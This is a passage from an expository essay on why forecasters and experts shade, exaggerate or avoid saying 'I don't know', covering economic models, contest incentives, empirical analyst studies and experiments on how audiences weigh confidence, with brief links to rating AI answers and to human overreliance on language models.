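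If everyone behaved this way, only strong managers would ever turn the project down. An employer who judged managers on the decision alone would take a refusal as proof of strength, while a decision to invest would lower the employer's estimate of the chance that a manager was strong from 50% to 40%. Weak managers would therefore start refusing too. If managers cared only about reputation, refusing would stop helping their reputations only when weak managers refused as often as strong ones, 34% of the time. Even if weak managers refused only after bad signals, they would have to refuse after 71% of them to reach that rate, each time rejecting a project they thought would probably succeed.

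Levy's *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004) extends the problem to advice. Decision makers who care about their reputation contradict both the prior and other people's recommendations too often. Some avoid consulting advisers even when advice is free. Even advisers who care only about the outcome may stop reporting truthfully, because they expect the decision maker to lean against what they recommend. The organisation can then lose the benefit of good advice. The working paper *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000) shows the same excessive contradiction without any competition for wages or jobs, so the wish to stand out from rivals isn't needed to explain it.

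Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, reaches a different result for stock analysts. In Trueman's model, analysts release forecasts closer to prior earnings expectations than their information warrants, and they imitate forecasts that other analysts have already announced. The weak analysts are the ones who issue forecasts close to those of others. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite the model as the first analysis of forecasters who have private information about their own talent.

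Weak experts gain by imitating what the audience expects of strong ones, which may be agreement or dissent. Strong analysts' signals tend to be close to the truth and therefore to each other, so an analyst can look able by agreeing with another who may be strong. In the investment example, only strong managers had good enough information to reject a project that everyone else liked, so rejecting it made a manager look able. Even when experts know their own ability, then, the direction of their bias depends on what the audience expects strong experts to do.

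### Why experts avoid saying "I don't know"

Some questions can't be answered in advance by anyone, such as what effect a policy unlike any tried before will have. In *I Don't Know*, a working paper later published in the *American Political Science Review*, Backus and Little (2018) ask why even good experts avoid admitting that a question is unanswerable. In their model, only competent experts can tell whether a question is answerable.

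In an example with invented numbers, half of the experts are strong and half are weak. They are asked yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely, and 60% of the questions are answerable. A strong expert knows the answer to an answerable question and recognises an unanswerable one. A weak expert can't tell whether a question is answerable and doesn't know the answer if it is.

If everyone were honest, strong experts would say "I don't know" to 40% of questions and weak experts would say it to all of them. An expert who said "I don't know" would have a 0.4/1.4, or 29%, chance of being strong. Observers would conclude that anyone who gave an answer was strong. Weak experts would therefore guess, and so would strong experts faced with an unanswerable question.

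Checking the answers later may not stop uninformed experts from guessing, because a guess is right half the time. If the audience knows that uninformed experts guess, it puts the chance that an expert is strong at 62% after a right answer and 29% after a wrong one. An expert who guesses blindly therefore gets an average rating of 45%, compared with 29% for admitting ignorance.

Backus and Little restrict what the audience may believe, so it cannot simply treat "I don't know" as the wise reply of a strong expert. A strong expert with an unanswerable question and a weak expert are equally ignorant of the answer. If the audience checks only the answer, both experts face the same choice with the same prospects, so the audience has no reason to think that one would admit ignorance and the other wouldn't. An admission then always counts against the expert, because weak experts are ignorant more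 often.

If the audience checks whether the question was answerable, the strong expert can safely say "I don't know", because strong experts say it only when the question is unanswerable. A weak expert who says it risks the check showing that a competent person would have known the answer. Guessing is also risky for the weak expert, because no strong expert would answer an unanswerable question.

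Here is how often experts guess in the example under each kind of check:

| What the audience later learns | Weak experts guess | Strong experts guess on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | always | always |
| The right answer | always | always |
| Whether the question was answerable | 80% of the time | never |
| Both | 40% of the time | never |

If the audience learns only whether the question was answerable, an expert who admits ignorance on an unanswerable question has an 83% chance of being strong, up from 29%. Weak experts still guess often, because the audience can't tell their guesses on answerable questions from knowledge. If the audience also learns the right answer, weak experts guess half as often. They would have no reason to guess if only half of the questions were answerable.

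An audience that doesn't know the answer can still run the check that protects strong experts, by asking other specialists whether the available evidence could have settled the question. The table's first row applies to a rater who compares two AI answers without looking anything up, and the second row applies to a rater with an answer key. Neither rater can distinguish a model that recognises an unanswerable question from one that is merely ignorant.

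### Audiences that discount and audiences that believe

Exaggeration does more harm when listeners don't allow for it. In the example where everyone reports 1.2 times their honest forecast, a listener who knows this can divide a report of 2.4 by 1.2 to recover the honest forecast of 2. A listener who doesn't know will expect an outcome of 2.4, and will put the chance that the forecaster is strong at 85% instead of 76%.

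Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, analyze an audience with both kinds of listener. Their speaker knows the true value and wants listeners to act as if it were higher, like a stock analyst whose firm earns money when investors buy. Unlike the experts above, the speaker is not trying to look able, since the model leaves out ability.

If all listeners are fully rational, the analyst can't fool them on average. Listeners know about the bias and correct for it, and the conflict of interest costs information without making anyone too optimistic. Naive listeners change this. Let the true value be x, and suppose that the analyst wants the average response to be x + b. A share α of listeners believe whatever they hear, and the rest work out x from the message. The analyst then reports

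message = x + b/α.

Suppose the true value is 10, the analyst wants an average response of 11, and a quarter of listeners are naive. The analyst says 14. The naive listeners respond with 14 and the others with 10, which averages to 11. If only a tenth of listeners were naive, the analyst would have to say 20 to get the same average. Naive listeners are therefore misled by more when there are fewer of them, while sophisticated listeners learn the truth in both cases.

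A fixed habit of discounting doesn't protect the naive listeners. If they always subtracted 2 from the analyst's number, the analyst would say 16 instead of 14, and the listeners would still respond with 14. To avoid being misled, a listener has to know how the speaker chooses the message.

Inflation has a limit because the analyst doesn't want the average response to go above 11. With only one listener, who has a 25% chance of being naive, the analyst uses the same formula and says 14 but is worse off, because a naive listener responds with 14, much more than the analyst wanted, and a sophisticated one responds with 10, which is too low. The analyst would be better off if the listener were known to be naive. In this version nobody has to be naive, since the analyst will inflate as long as they believe the listener might be.

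Kartik and colleagues show that a dislike of lying can also sustain inflated language. If speakers dislike a lie more the further it is from the truth, they exaggerate until their dislike of going slightly further would equal the benefit. Fully rational listeners correct for the exaggeration, so nobody is deceived, but the language stays inflated. Similarly, most recommendation letters are enthusiastic, and experienced readers look for degrees of enthusiasm.

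This decoding works fully only if the scale has no upper end. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds that some speakers with high values all send the same top messages, however much lying hurts them. Confidence stops at 100%. If experts habitually added 40 percentage points to their honest probability, anyone at 60% or more would say 100%, and even a listener who knew about the habit couldn't tell a 65% chance from a 95% one.

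Whether a financial firm wants to remove its analysts' conflict of interest also depends on the audience. If all listeners are fully rational, the firm gains from separating research from investment banking, because the conflict only makes its analysts less informative. But if some investors are naive, the firm may prefer to keep the conflict. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason for regulators to require the separation.

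### Which assumptions predict which bias

The models disagree about direction because they make different assumptions about what experts know, what they want and what audiences can learn:

| Assumptions | Predicted behaviour | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters don't know their ability; the audience sees the outcome and takes forecasts at face value | Shading toward the public expectation | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
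| The same, but the audience understands the incentive | Vague forecasts with no average bias | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| Forecasters know their ability well; the audience sees the outcome | Exaggeration | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| A manager wants to look like a fast learner; the market never sees the true state | Exaggeration at first, too little revision later | Prendergast and Stole |
| Analysts have private information about their ability and can see earlier forecasts | Forecasts too close to prior expectations and to other analysts | Trueman |
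| Managers have no private knowledge of their ability | Herding | Avery and Chevalier |
| Managers have enough private knowledge of their ability | Excessive contradiction of others | Avery and Chevalier |
| Decision makers care about reputation and can consult advisers | Excessive contradiction of the prior and of advice | Levy |
| Some questions are unanswerable; the audience can check only the answer | Guessing instead of "I don't know" | Backus and Little |
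| The same, but the audience can check whether the question was answerable | Competent experts admit ignorance | Backus and Little |
| A speaker wants a higher response; some listeners are naive | Inflated claims that deceive only the naive | Kartik and colleagues |

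## Contests for the most accurate forecast, and what real forecasters do

A prize for the most accurate forecast can make forecasters exaggerate even if they know nothing about their own ability. Such prizes are common. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, surveys economists twice a year and typically publishes an article about whoever was most accurate over the previous six months. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a fully attentive public would look at the size of everyone's errors, but it is easier to remember who came first.

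Their contest model has the same public expectation μ, with precision ν, and the same private signals, with precision τ, as their model of reputation. A very large number of forecasters submit forecasts at the same time. The closest forecast wins, and forecasters who tie share the prize. With so many entrants, somebody always hits the outcome exactly, so a forecaster who reports c wins only if the outcome is c. The forecaster therefore chooses c to maximize

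(density of the outcome at c, given the signal) / (density of rivals' forecasts at c, if the outcome is c).

The top of the fraction measures the chance of being right, and the bottom measures how many rivals would share the prize.

### Why it pays to leave the crowd

The chance of being right is highest at the honest forecast. But rivals also give weight to the public expectation, so fewer of them are right when the outcome is far from it. In the earlier example with μ = 0, τ = ν = 1 and a signal of 2, the honest forecast is 1. If all rivals are honest, moving from 1 to 1.1 lowers the chance of being right by 1% and the number of fellow winners by 10%. The chance of being right falls so little because the honest forecast is at the peak of a bell curve, where the curve is nearly flat.

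Against honest rivals, the forecaster should go all the way to 2, the raw signal. The chance of being right is 63% lower there than at 1, but there are 78% fewer fellow winners, so the expected prize is 65% higher. (If the public information were more than about 1.6 times as precise as the signal, there would be no best forecast, because going further out would always pay.)

Rivals who reason the same way will also spread out, which makes it less rewarding to stand far from the public expectation. Ottaviani and Sørensen find an equilibrium in which everyone reports

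c = C · s + (1 − C) · μ, with C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν.

In the example, C is about 0.62 and the forecaster reports about 1.24. The same forecaster would report 0.5 to impress a trusting audience that judges reputation. The table lists the weight on the private signal under each motive.

| Precision of the signal relative to public information | Shading for reputation | Honest forecast | Contest |
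|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Forecasters with poor private information exaggerate the most, tripling the honest weight in the first row. For the extreme case, Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Laster and colleagues (1999), who studied a contest in which forecasters have no private information and all share the same public information. With very many forecasters, the forecasts spread as widely as the public's uncertainty about the outcome. A wide range of published opinions therefore doesn't prove that anyone knows something the others don't.

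As with experts who exaggerate to look able, a reader who expects the exaggeration can correct for it and recover the honest forecast.

### Mixing reputation with competition

Most forecasters presumably want both to win and to look well informed. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives by multiplying the payoffs:

payoff = (reputation payoff)^δ · (contest payoff)^(1 − δ).

The reputation payoff falls as the outcome gets further from the signal that the audience infers. Writing θ = δ/(1 − δ) for the strength of reputation relative to competition, the equilibrium weight on the signal is

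α(θ) = [√(τ² + 4ντ − 8θν²/(τ + ν)) − τ] / 2ν.

With θ = 0 this is the contest weight C, and a larger θ pulls the forecast back toward the public expectation. The two motives cancel, leaving the forecast honest, only when

θ = τν / [2(τ + ν)].

In the example this happens at θ = 0.25. The forecaster with a signal of 2 then reports 1, compared with 1.24 at θ = 0 and 0.73 at θ = 0.5. As θ approaches 1, the report approaches zero, the public expectation. Beyond that point this kind of equilibrium does not exist, and forecasters send vague messages, as they do when only reputation matters.

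The ratio that produces honesty depends on how precise the signal is, so a forecaster who is honest on one question may not be on the next. With θ still at 0.25 and the public precision still at 1, a forecaster whose signal is half as precise as the public information gives it a weight of 0.23 instead of the honest 0.33, which is shading. If the signal is three times as precise, the weight is 0.76 instead of 0.75, a slight exaggeration.

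### One prize for the best probability

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster who is paid the score. Most organisers instead rank forecasters by score and reward the top of the list, and then honesty can lose. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event fails to happen, which by their own estimate has a 20% chance. By reporting anything above 90%, they win whenever the event happens, an 80% chance. Their expected score gets worse, but only the ranking matters for the prize. (A rater who picks the better of two AI answers also runs a contest with one winner, usually without an outcome to score them against.)

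Some contestants do reason this way. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a competition to predict American college basketball games, held on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. He said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A small departure from the other forecasts can win more often than an extreme one. Suppose three forecasters predict a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest forecast wins. If all three say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one moves just below 0.5, that forecaster is closest to almost every outcome below 0.5 and wins nearly half the time. A forecaster who goes all the way to 0 is closest only to outcomes below 0.25 and wins a quarter of the time.

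Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness can make honesty strictly better than every alternative for every forecaster. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but such a rule has only finitely many possible results, since each set of outcomes produces one winner. Some different reports must therefore lead to the same result.

They propose a lottery. Each forecaster gets a score between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score plus 1. With n forecasters,

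chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) · (own score − average score of the others).

Forecasters can't influence each other's scores, so each one maximizes their chance of winning by maximizing their own expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, they do that by reporting honestly. In the two-person example, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 80%, and 49.4% of the time by reporting 95%.

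The method's weakness is that, on a single question with n forecasters, even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning can't exceed 2/n. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other method that guarantees honesty is better at picking the more accurate of two forecasters on one question. With many questions, they hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the outcomes are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honesty is still the best strategy as long as forecasters believe that information about one question is irrelevant to the others.

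Organisers who only want an accurate average might prefer to let forecasters exaggerate. If the outcome in the running example is 2, honest forecasts would average 1 and contest forecasts would average 1.24, which is closer. A simple average of honest forecasts gives too much weight to the public expectation, because every forecast includes it. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge a similar result by Lichtendahl and colleagues, but reply that better ways of combining forecasts beat simple averaging and can take advantage of honest reports.

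### Checking whether forecasts predict their own errors

Researchers can't see real forecasters' private signals, but they can measure the errors. The error of an honest forecast can't be predicted from the forecast itself. If forecasts above the public expectation regularly turned out too high, the forecaster could have reduced the error by moving them closer to that expectation.

In the example, the average outcome after a signal of 2 is 1, whatever the forecaster reports. A contest forecast of 1.24 is then too high by 0.24 on average, and a shaded forecast of 0.5 is too low by 0.5. Researchers estimate the line

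forecast − outcome = a + β · (forecast − public expectation),

where β equals 1 minus the ratio of the honest weight to the actual weight on the signal. Honest forecasts give β = 0. Exaggeration makes it positive (0.19 for the contest in the example), and shading makes it negative. The public expectation is usually the consensus, an average of other forecasters' published forecasts.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) count errors instead. As Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann explain, an honest forecast should be equally likely to be too high or too low, whether it lies above or below the consensus. A forecaster who exaggerates will overshoot more than half the time. In the contest example, a forecast of 1.24 overshoots 63% of the time. Counting also prevents a few very large errors from dominating the result.

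These tests replaced some misleading evidence of herding. Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes do, because cautious people don't predict surprises they have no information about. The smaller variation therefore doesn't prove herding, though journalists have taken it as a sign. Forecasts close to the consensus don't prove herding either, since a poorly informed analyst has little honest reason to depart from it.

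### Exaggeration in earnings and growth forecasts

Most of these tests have found exaggeration. In *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, Zitzewitz (2001) used I/B/E/S, a database of stock analysts' earnings forecasts, and found that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. At that rate, an analyst whose honest forecast was 10 cents a share above the consensus would publish one 24 cents above it. According to Marinovic and colleagues, Bernhardt and colleagues also found that analysts lean away from the consensus, and Pierdzioch and colleagues report the same for forecasts of housing construction.

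Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, studied 1,367,599 earnings forecasts made by 5,306 analysts between 1985 and 2001, a much larger sample than most. They estimated β at 0.19, which means analysts exaggerated by a factor of about 1.2. But β differed greatly between forecasts above and below the consensus. For those above, it was 0.75, so three-quarters of the extra distance from the consensus turned out to be error. For those below, it was −0.14, a sign of shading. Analysts overshot 67% of the time when they were more favourable than the consensus, but only 41% of the time when they were less favourable. Over the whole sample they overshot 50.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from honest forecasts.

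Neither the contest model nor the basic reputation model predicts that asymmetry, since both treat high and low forecasts alike. Chen and Jiang suggest that analysts want to please the managers of the companies they cover. They found that analysts favoured good news more strongly when their employer later did underwriting business for the company.

Economic forecasters don't have the same reason to flatter anyone. Marinovic and colleagues fitted their mixed model to 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth published by *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that an honest forecaster would have given the private signal a weight of 0.13, but the actual weight was 0.27.

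| Forecasts | Published distance from the consensus or public expectation, relative to the honest distance |
|---|---|
| Company earnings (Zitzewitz) | 2.4 |
| Economic growth (Marinovic and colleagues) | 2.0 |
| Company earnings, all forecasts (Chen and Jiang) | 1.2 |
| The same, forecasts above the consensus | 4.0 |
| The same, forecasts below the consensus | 0.9 |

Marinovic and colleagues estimated the reputation share δ at 0.0047 and could not rule out that it was zero. The size of δ depends on the units of the model, so even a small value can matter. With their estimated precisions, a δ of about 0.0135 would have been enough for complete honesty, and a pure contest would have produced a weight of 0.32 instead of 0.27. On these estimates, reputation offset more than a quarter of the exaggeration that competition would have caused.

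According to Marinovic and colleagues' summary, Lamont (2002) found that older and more established forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. This fits the idea that people exaggerate once they have learned how good they are. It could also be that forecasters care less about their reputation late in their careers, or that they become more overconfident.

### Evidence on the other side

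The statistical case is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Keane and Runkle argued that professional forecasters have good reason to be accurate because they sell their forecasts, and questioned whether the measured biases were statistically significant. When an unforeseen shock hits the economy, nearly all forecasters miss in the same direction. The *Business Week* data contain about 40 forecasts a year but only 33 outcomes in total. If the errors of 40 forecasters had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, their average forecast would be about as precise as the average of two forecasters with independent errors.

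This objection is strongest against the growth forecasts, because Marinovic and colleagues assumed independent observations when they calculated significance. Chen and Jiang allowed for shared errors among all forecasts for the same industry and quarter. This reduced their effective sample to roughly 0.33% of its nominal size, or about 4,500 observations, but the average exaggeration was still almost ten standard errors from zero. Ottaviani and Sørensen also credit Zitzewitz with accounting for correlated errors. I therefore think the exaggeration in earnings forecasts is real, though estimates of its size differ by a factor of two.

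Other methods have found signs of herding. *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (Emory Business, 2011) describes a study by Jegadeesh and Kim of stock recommendations for some 5,714 firms between 1993 and 2005. Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst moved away from the consensus than when one moved toward it. Investors would react this way if they knew that analysts herd, since an analyst who dissents anyway must have strong information. But they may also react this way just because a dissenting recommendation contains more news.

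*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses a model in which forecasts bunch together as more forecasters join if and only if forecasters have an incentive to herd. It reports strong evidence of such an incentive, using the I/B/E/S data and a natural experiment. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, estimate that when one analyst's new forecast is a cent above another's latest, the other revises upward by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. They found no support for the idea that career concerns cause either herding or its opposite. Analysts may simply learn from each other, which would be a good reason to move their forecasts closer together.

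### Strategy or sincere overconfidence

Even solid evidence that forecasters exaggerate doesn't show that they do it on purpose. Suppose a forecaster in the running example sincerely believes that their signal is 1.62 times as precise as the public information, when the two are equally precise. They will give the signal a weight of 1.62/2.62, or 0.62, and after a signal of 2 they will report 1.24. A forecaster trying to win the contest would report the same number, for this signal and every other. Tests based only on forecasts and errors can't distinguish the overconfident forecaster from one who knows the true precision and exaggerates to win.

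The strategic forecaster privately expects an outcome of 1, with a variance of 0.5, while the overconfident one expects 1.24, with a variance of 0.38. Marinovic and colleagues accept that overconfidence could explain their results, and estimate that it would do so if forecasters thought their signals were 2.4 times as precise as they were. They also suspect that their estimate of exaggeration is too high, because forecasters who start from different opinions or models will disagree more than the paper's model allows for.

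Chen and Jiang tried to separate the explanations by comparing analysts. They measured ability by how often an analyst's forecast was on the same side of the consensus as the actual earnings. Exaggerating a forecast moves it further from the consensus but keeps it on the same side, so it doesn't affect this measure. They reasoned that overconfident analysts take too much credit for past success, so a good track record should make them exaggerate more. Among analysts with similar records, ability should make no difference, because overconfident analysts don't know their true ability. Analysts with better records did exaggerate more. But among those with similar records, the less able ones exaggerated more, and Chen and Jiang concluded that these analysts knew their limits and were gambling to stand out.

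That result could also arise without any strategy. Suppose two analysts with the same record both give their signals a weight of 0.5, because neither knows how good they are. If one signal deserves a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, the more able analyst gives theirs too little weight and the less able one too much. Chen and Jiang's other findings are harder to explain this way. Analysts exaggerated more about heavily traded stocks, where bold forecasts can bring in more trading commissions, and they distorted their forecasts less early in their careers, when mistakes do the most damage to a reputation.

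Anonymous surveys offer another way to separate strategic exaggeration from overconfidence. Forecasters who exaggerate to win public credit have no reason to do so when their names are hidden, but overconfident forecasters will exaggerate anyway. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts under code numbers. Marinovic and colleagues found that its forecasts were even more widely spread than those in a survey that names its forecasters. This seems to be evidence against strategic exaggeration, but the spread also depends on who takes part and how good their information is.

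The comparison has a more basic problem. Industry experts told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often seem to send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have prepared for publication, which saves effort and avoids the embarrassment of an editor noticing two different forecasts. The best test would match each person's anonymous forecasts with their public ones. If the anonymous forecasts were closer to the consensus and more accurate, that would be good evidence that the public ones were strategic. If the two sets were identical, the forecasters might be overconfident, or they might have reused their public forecasts in the survey.

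## Whether listeners reward confident speakers

Forecasters gain by exaggerating, on purpose or not, only if it impresses their listeners. The economists assume in their models that listeners either reason perfectly or take forecasts at face value. Psychologists have tested how people respond to confident advice, and some think people use a shortcut called the confidence heuristic, taking a speaker's confidence as evidence that the speaker knows the answer.

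Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is often sensible. Suppose that half of all speakers know the answer to a question, and that those who know it sound confident 80% of the time, while those who don't sound confident 30% of the time. A confident speaker then has a 73% chance of knowing the answer, and an unsure one has a 22% chance. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that when police conduct line-ups properly, witnesses' first identifications are surprisingly accurate if made with high confidence and prone to error if made with low confidence.

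The shortcut fails when ignorant speakers can sound confident without being penalized. If they learn to sound confident 80% of the time, as often as knowledgeable speakers do, a confident speaker has only a 50% chance of knowing the answer, but listeners who keep their old habit will still put that chance at 73%. Some advisers have a good reason to exploit this. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that many professionals earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not the advice is accurate.

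In early experiments, advisers chose how confident to sound, and the confident ones tended to be more accurate. Researchers couldn't tell whether people who followed the confident advisers were gullible or were sensibly treating confidence as evidence of accuracy. Later researchers therefore set confidence and accuracy separately.

### Choosing between advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the second and third experiments, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed. In the third, it also affected the students' estimates of how many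 stocks had moved in the direction each adviser thought more likely.

To see why that last belief is a mistake, suppose that two advisers make the same predictions about whether each of ten stocks will rise or fall, and seven are right. One adviser states 70% confidence in every prediction and the other states 95%. A client who counts correct predictions should rate them equally, but a client who used a proper scoring rule would choose the adviser who says 70%.

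Some people distrust high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, measured how reflective people were with a short test designed to tempt them into quick wrong answers. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that the outcome was close to certain. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, people with a greater "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser.

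Competition between advisers can make them more overconfident. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. Overconfidence helped them sell it whether they competed with other advisers or were each paired with a single customer, but the competing advisers were more overconfident. A third study found that competition increased overconfidence even when the advisers differed in quality.

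*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* (2009), a *New Scientist* article reposted by an investment blog, describes an experiment by Moore. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had picked. More confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their attraction to confidence outweighed this. The trend toward more precise answers disappeared when buyers had only one adviser, whose advice they could take or leave.

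A rater who picks one of two AI answers is like a buyer choosing among several advisers, except that the rater can read both answers in full and judge their content as well as their tone. The buyers couldn't read the advice before paying for it, so they had little besides confidence and past results to judge by.

### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Confidence can backfire once listeners learn of a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied this with invented witness testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a case in which one witness to a car accident was confident and another was not. People at first found the confident witness more credible, but they found the unconfident witness more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what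 they were doing earlier that day.

In a follow-up, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) had participants choose between two witnesses who gave opposing accounts of an accident. They concluded that confidence is persuasive because people initially presume a speaker is well calibrated, but that people drop this presumption when they get evidence about the speaker's calibration. If people used a simple confidence heuristic instead, they would keep admiring the confident speaker after a mistake.

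Sah and colleagues tested the two accounts in studies that offered prizes for accuracy. In the first, 184 participants estimated the weights of people in ten photographs. They made an estimate, received a fictional adviser's estimate and then revised their own. The researchers told participants, who saw only head and shoulders, that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unsure advisers 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one. Participants later rated the adviser on qualities such as competence and reliability.

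The second study had 377 participants and used five photographs. Some participants again got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy. The table shows the average credibility ratings in both studies and each adviser's calibration error over the five checked estimates, calculated from the average confidence.

| Adviser | Calibration error | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study with free feedback |
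|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.05 | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 0.70 | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 0.30 | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.95 | 2.23 | 2.39 |

As the calibration account predicts, confidence made advisers who were wrong less credible. But accuracy affected credibility more than calibration did. Unsure advisers who were right had a larger calibration error than unsure advisers who were wrong, yet participants found the accurate ones much more credible. In the second study, participants rated accurate advisers about equally whether or not they had been confident.

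Sah and colleagues also measured influence, which is how far a participant moved from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If a participant first guesses 150 pounds, the adviser suggests 170, and the participant changes the guess to 164, the influence is 0.7. In the first study, they measured this on five further photographs, for which the adviser gave no confidence level and participants got no feedback. Advisers who had been right earlier had an influence of 0.84, against 0.54 for those who had been wrong. How confident the advisers had been earlier made no significant difference. Even an adviser who had missed five times in a row could move people about halfway toward the advice, perhaps because participants believed the adviser had seen a better picture.

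### Uncertain events and unsure advisers

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) report 11 studies with 4,806 participants, which found that people dislike unsure advisers but don't generally dislike uncertain advice. An adviser who says "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" is describing an uncertain event, while one who says "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" is describing their own doubt.

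In most of these studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games. The advice was always good because it came from well-calibrated betting markets, and only the wording varied. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

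*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives the results for each kind of wording:

| Wording | Rating |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but…" | Worse than the same advice without it |
| "I am very confident that…" | Better than the same advice without it |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Better than "The Cubs will win" |
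| "I am X% confident that…" | About the same as certain advice |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse than "The Cubs will win" |

The result for "probably" is somewhat puzzling, since participants did not object to "more likely to win". Perhaps "probably" sounds more like the adviser's own doubt than a fact about the game.

In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. When one gave advice with certainty and the other gave "about" a specific percentage chance, 82% to 84% chose the one who gave the percentage, depending on the advisers' order. Advisers who claim false certainty may therefore be misjudging their audience. Gaertig and Simmons later cite Van Zant (2021), among others, for the view that advisers overstate their confidence partly on purpose, to present themselves well.

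This seems to contradict Price and Stone, whose students preferred the overconfident adviser. But both advisers in that study gave probabilities, so the students were choosing between moderate and extreme numbers. One of Gaertig and Simmons's studies also found that people preferred uncertain advice to certain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher. Both results could hold if people welcome a probability but like it to be high, which makes sense because a higher probability is more useful for making a decision.

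Numerical advice gave a similar result. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies in which 17,615 participants mostly predicted sports results. Participants made their own prediction and then saw an adviser's, which in ten of the studies came from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as a total of 45 points in a football game. Others also saw that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, with a bonus for accuracy. Adding the interval made people more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, though the increase was not always statistically significant.

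One possible reason is that people can see from an interval when their own guess is unreasonable. Someone who had guessed 70 points might see that this was outside the interval and switch to the adviser's number. The comparison was with a best guess given with no indication of its precision, so the result doesn't show that people prefer wide intervals to narrow ones. In Moore's market, buyers could compare several advisers' precision, and they favoured the more precise advisers.

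The sports studies may also overstate how well people would receive uncertain advice on questions of fact. Everybody knows that the result of a baseball game is uncertain, so a 57% forecast doesn't suggest that the adviser is ignorant. In Backus and Little's terms, the audience can tell that nobody could have known the answer. But the capital of Vanuatu is a settled fact, so an AI model that gives Luganville a 57% chance shows that it doesn't know. Percentages might still sound better than "I'm not sure" on such questions, but these experiments don't show this.

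### Relying on AI answers

People can rely on an answer without preferring it to another. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or attitude. They define overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities, for example by accepting a wrong answer. They argue that a confident tone contributes to overreliance because users mistake polished writing for reliable knowledge.

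Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested reliance in English, French, German and Japanese. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each language other than English. Each person saw only the opening words of an AI agent's replies, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and decided whether to rely on each reply. They did this for 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. The openings were plain or expressed weak, moderate or strong certainty.

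The researchers then combined these choices with the error rates of language models they had prompted to answer multiple-choice exam questions and express their certainty. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
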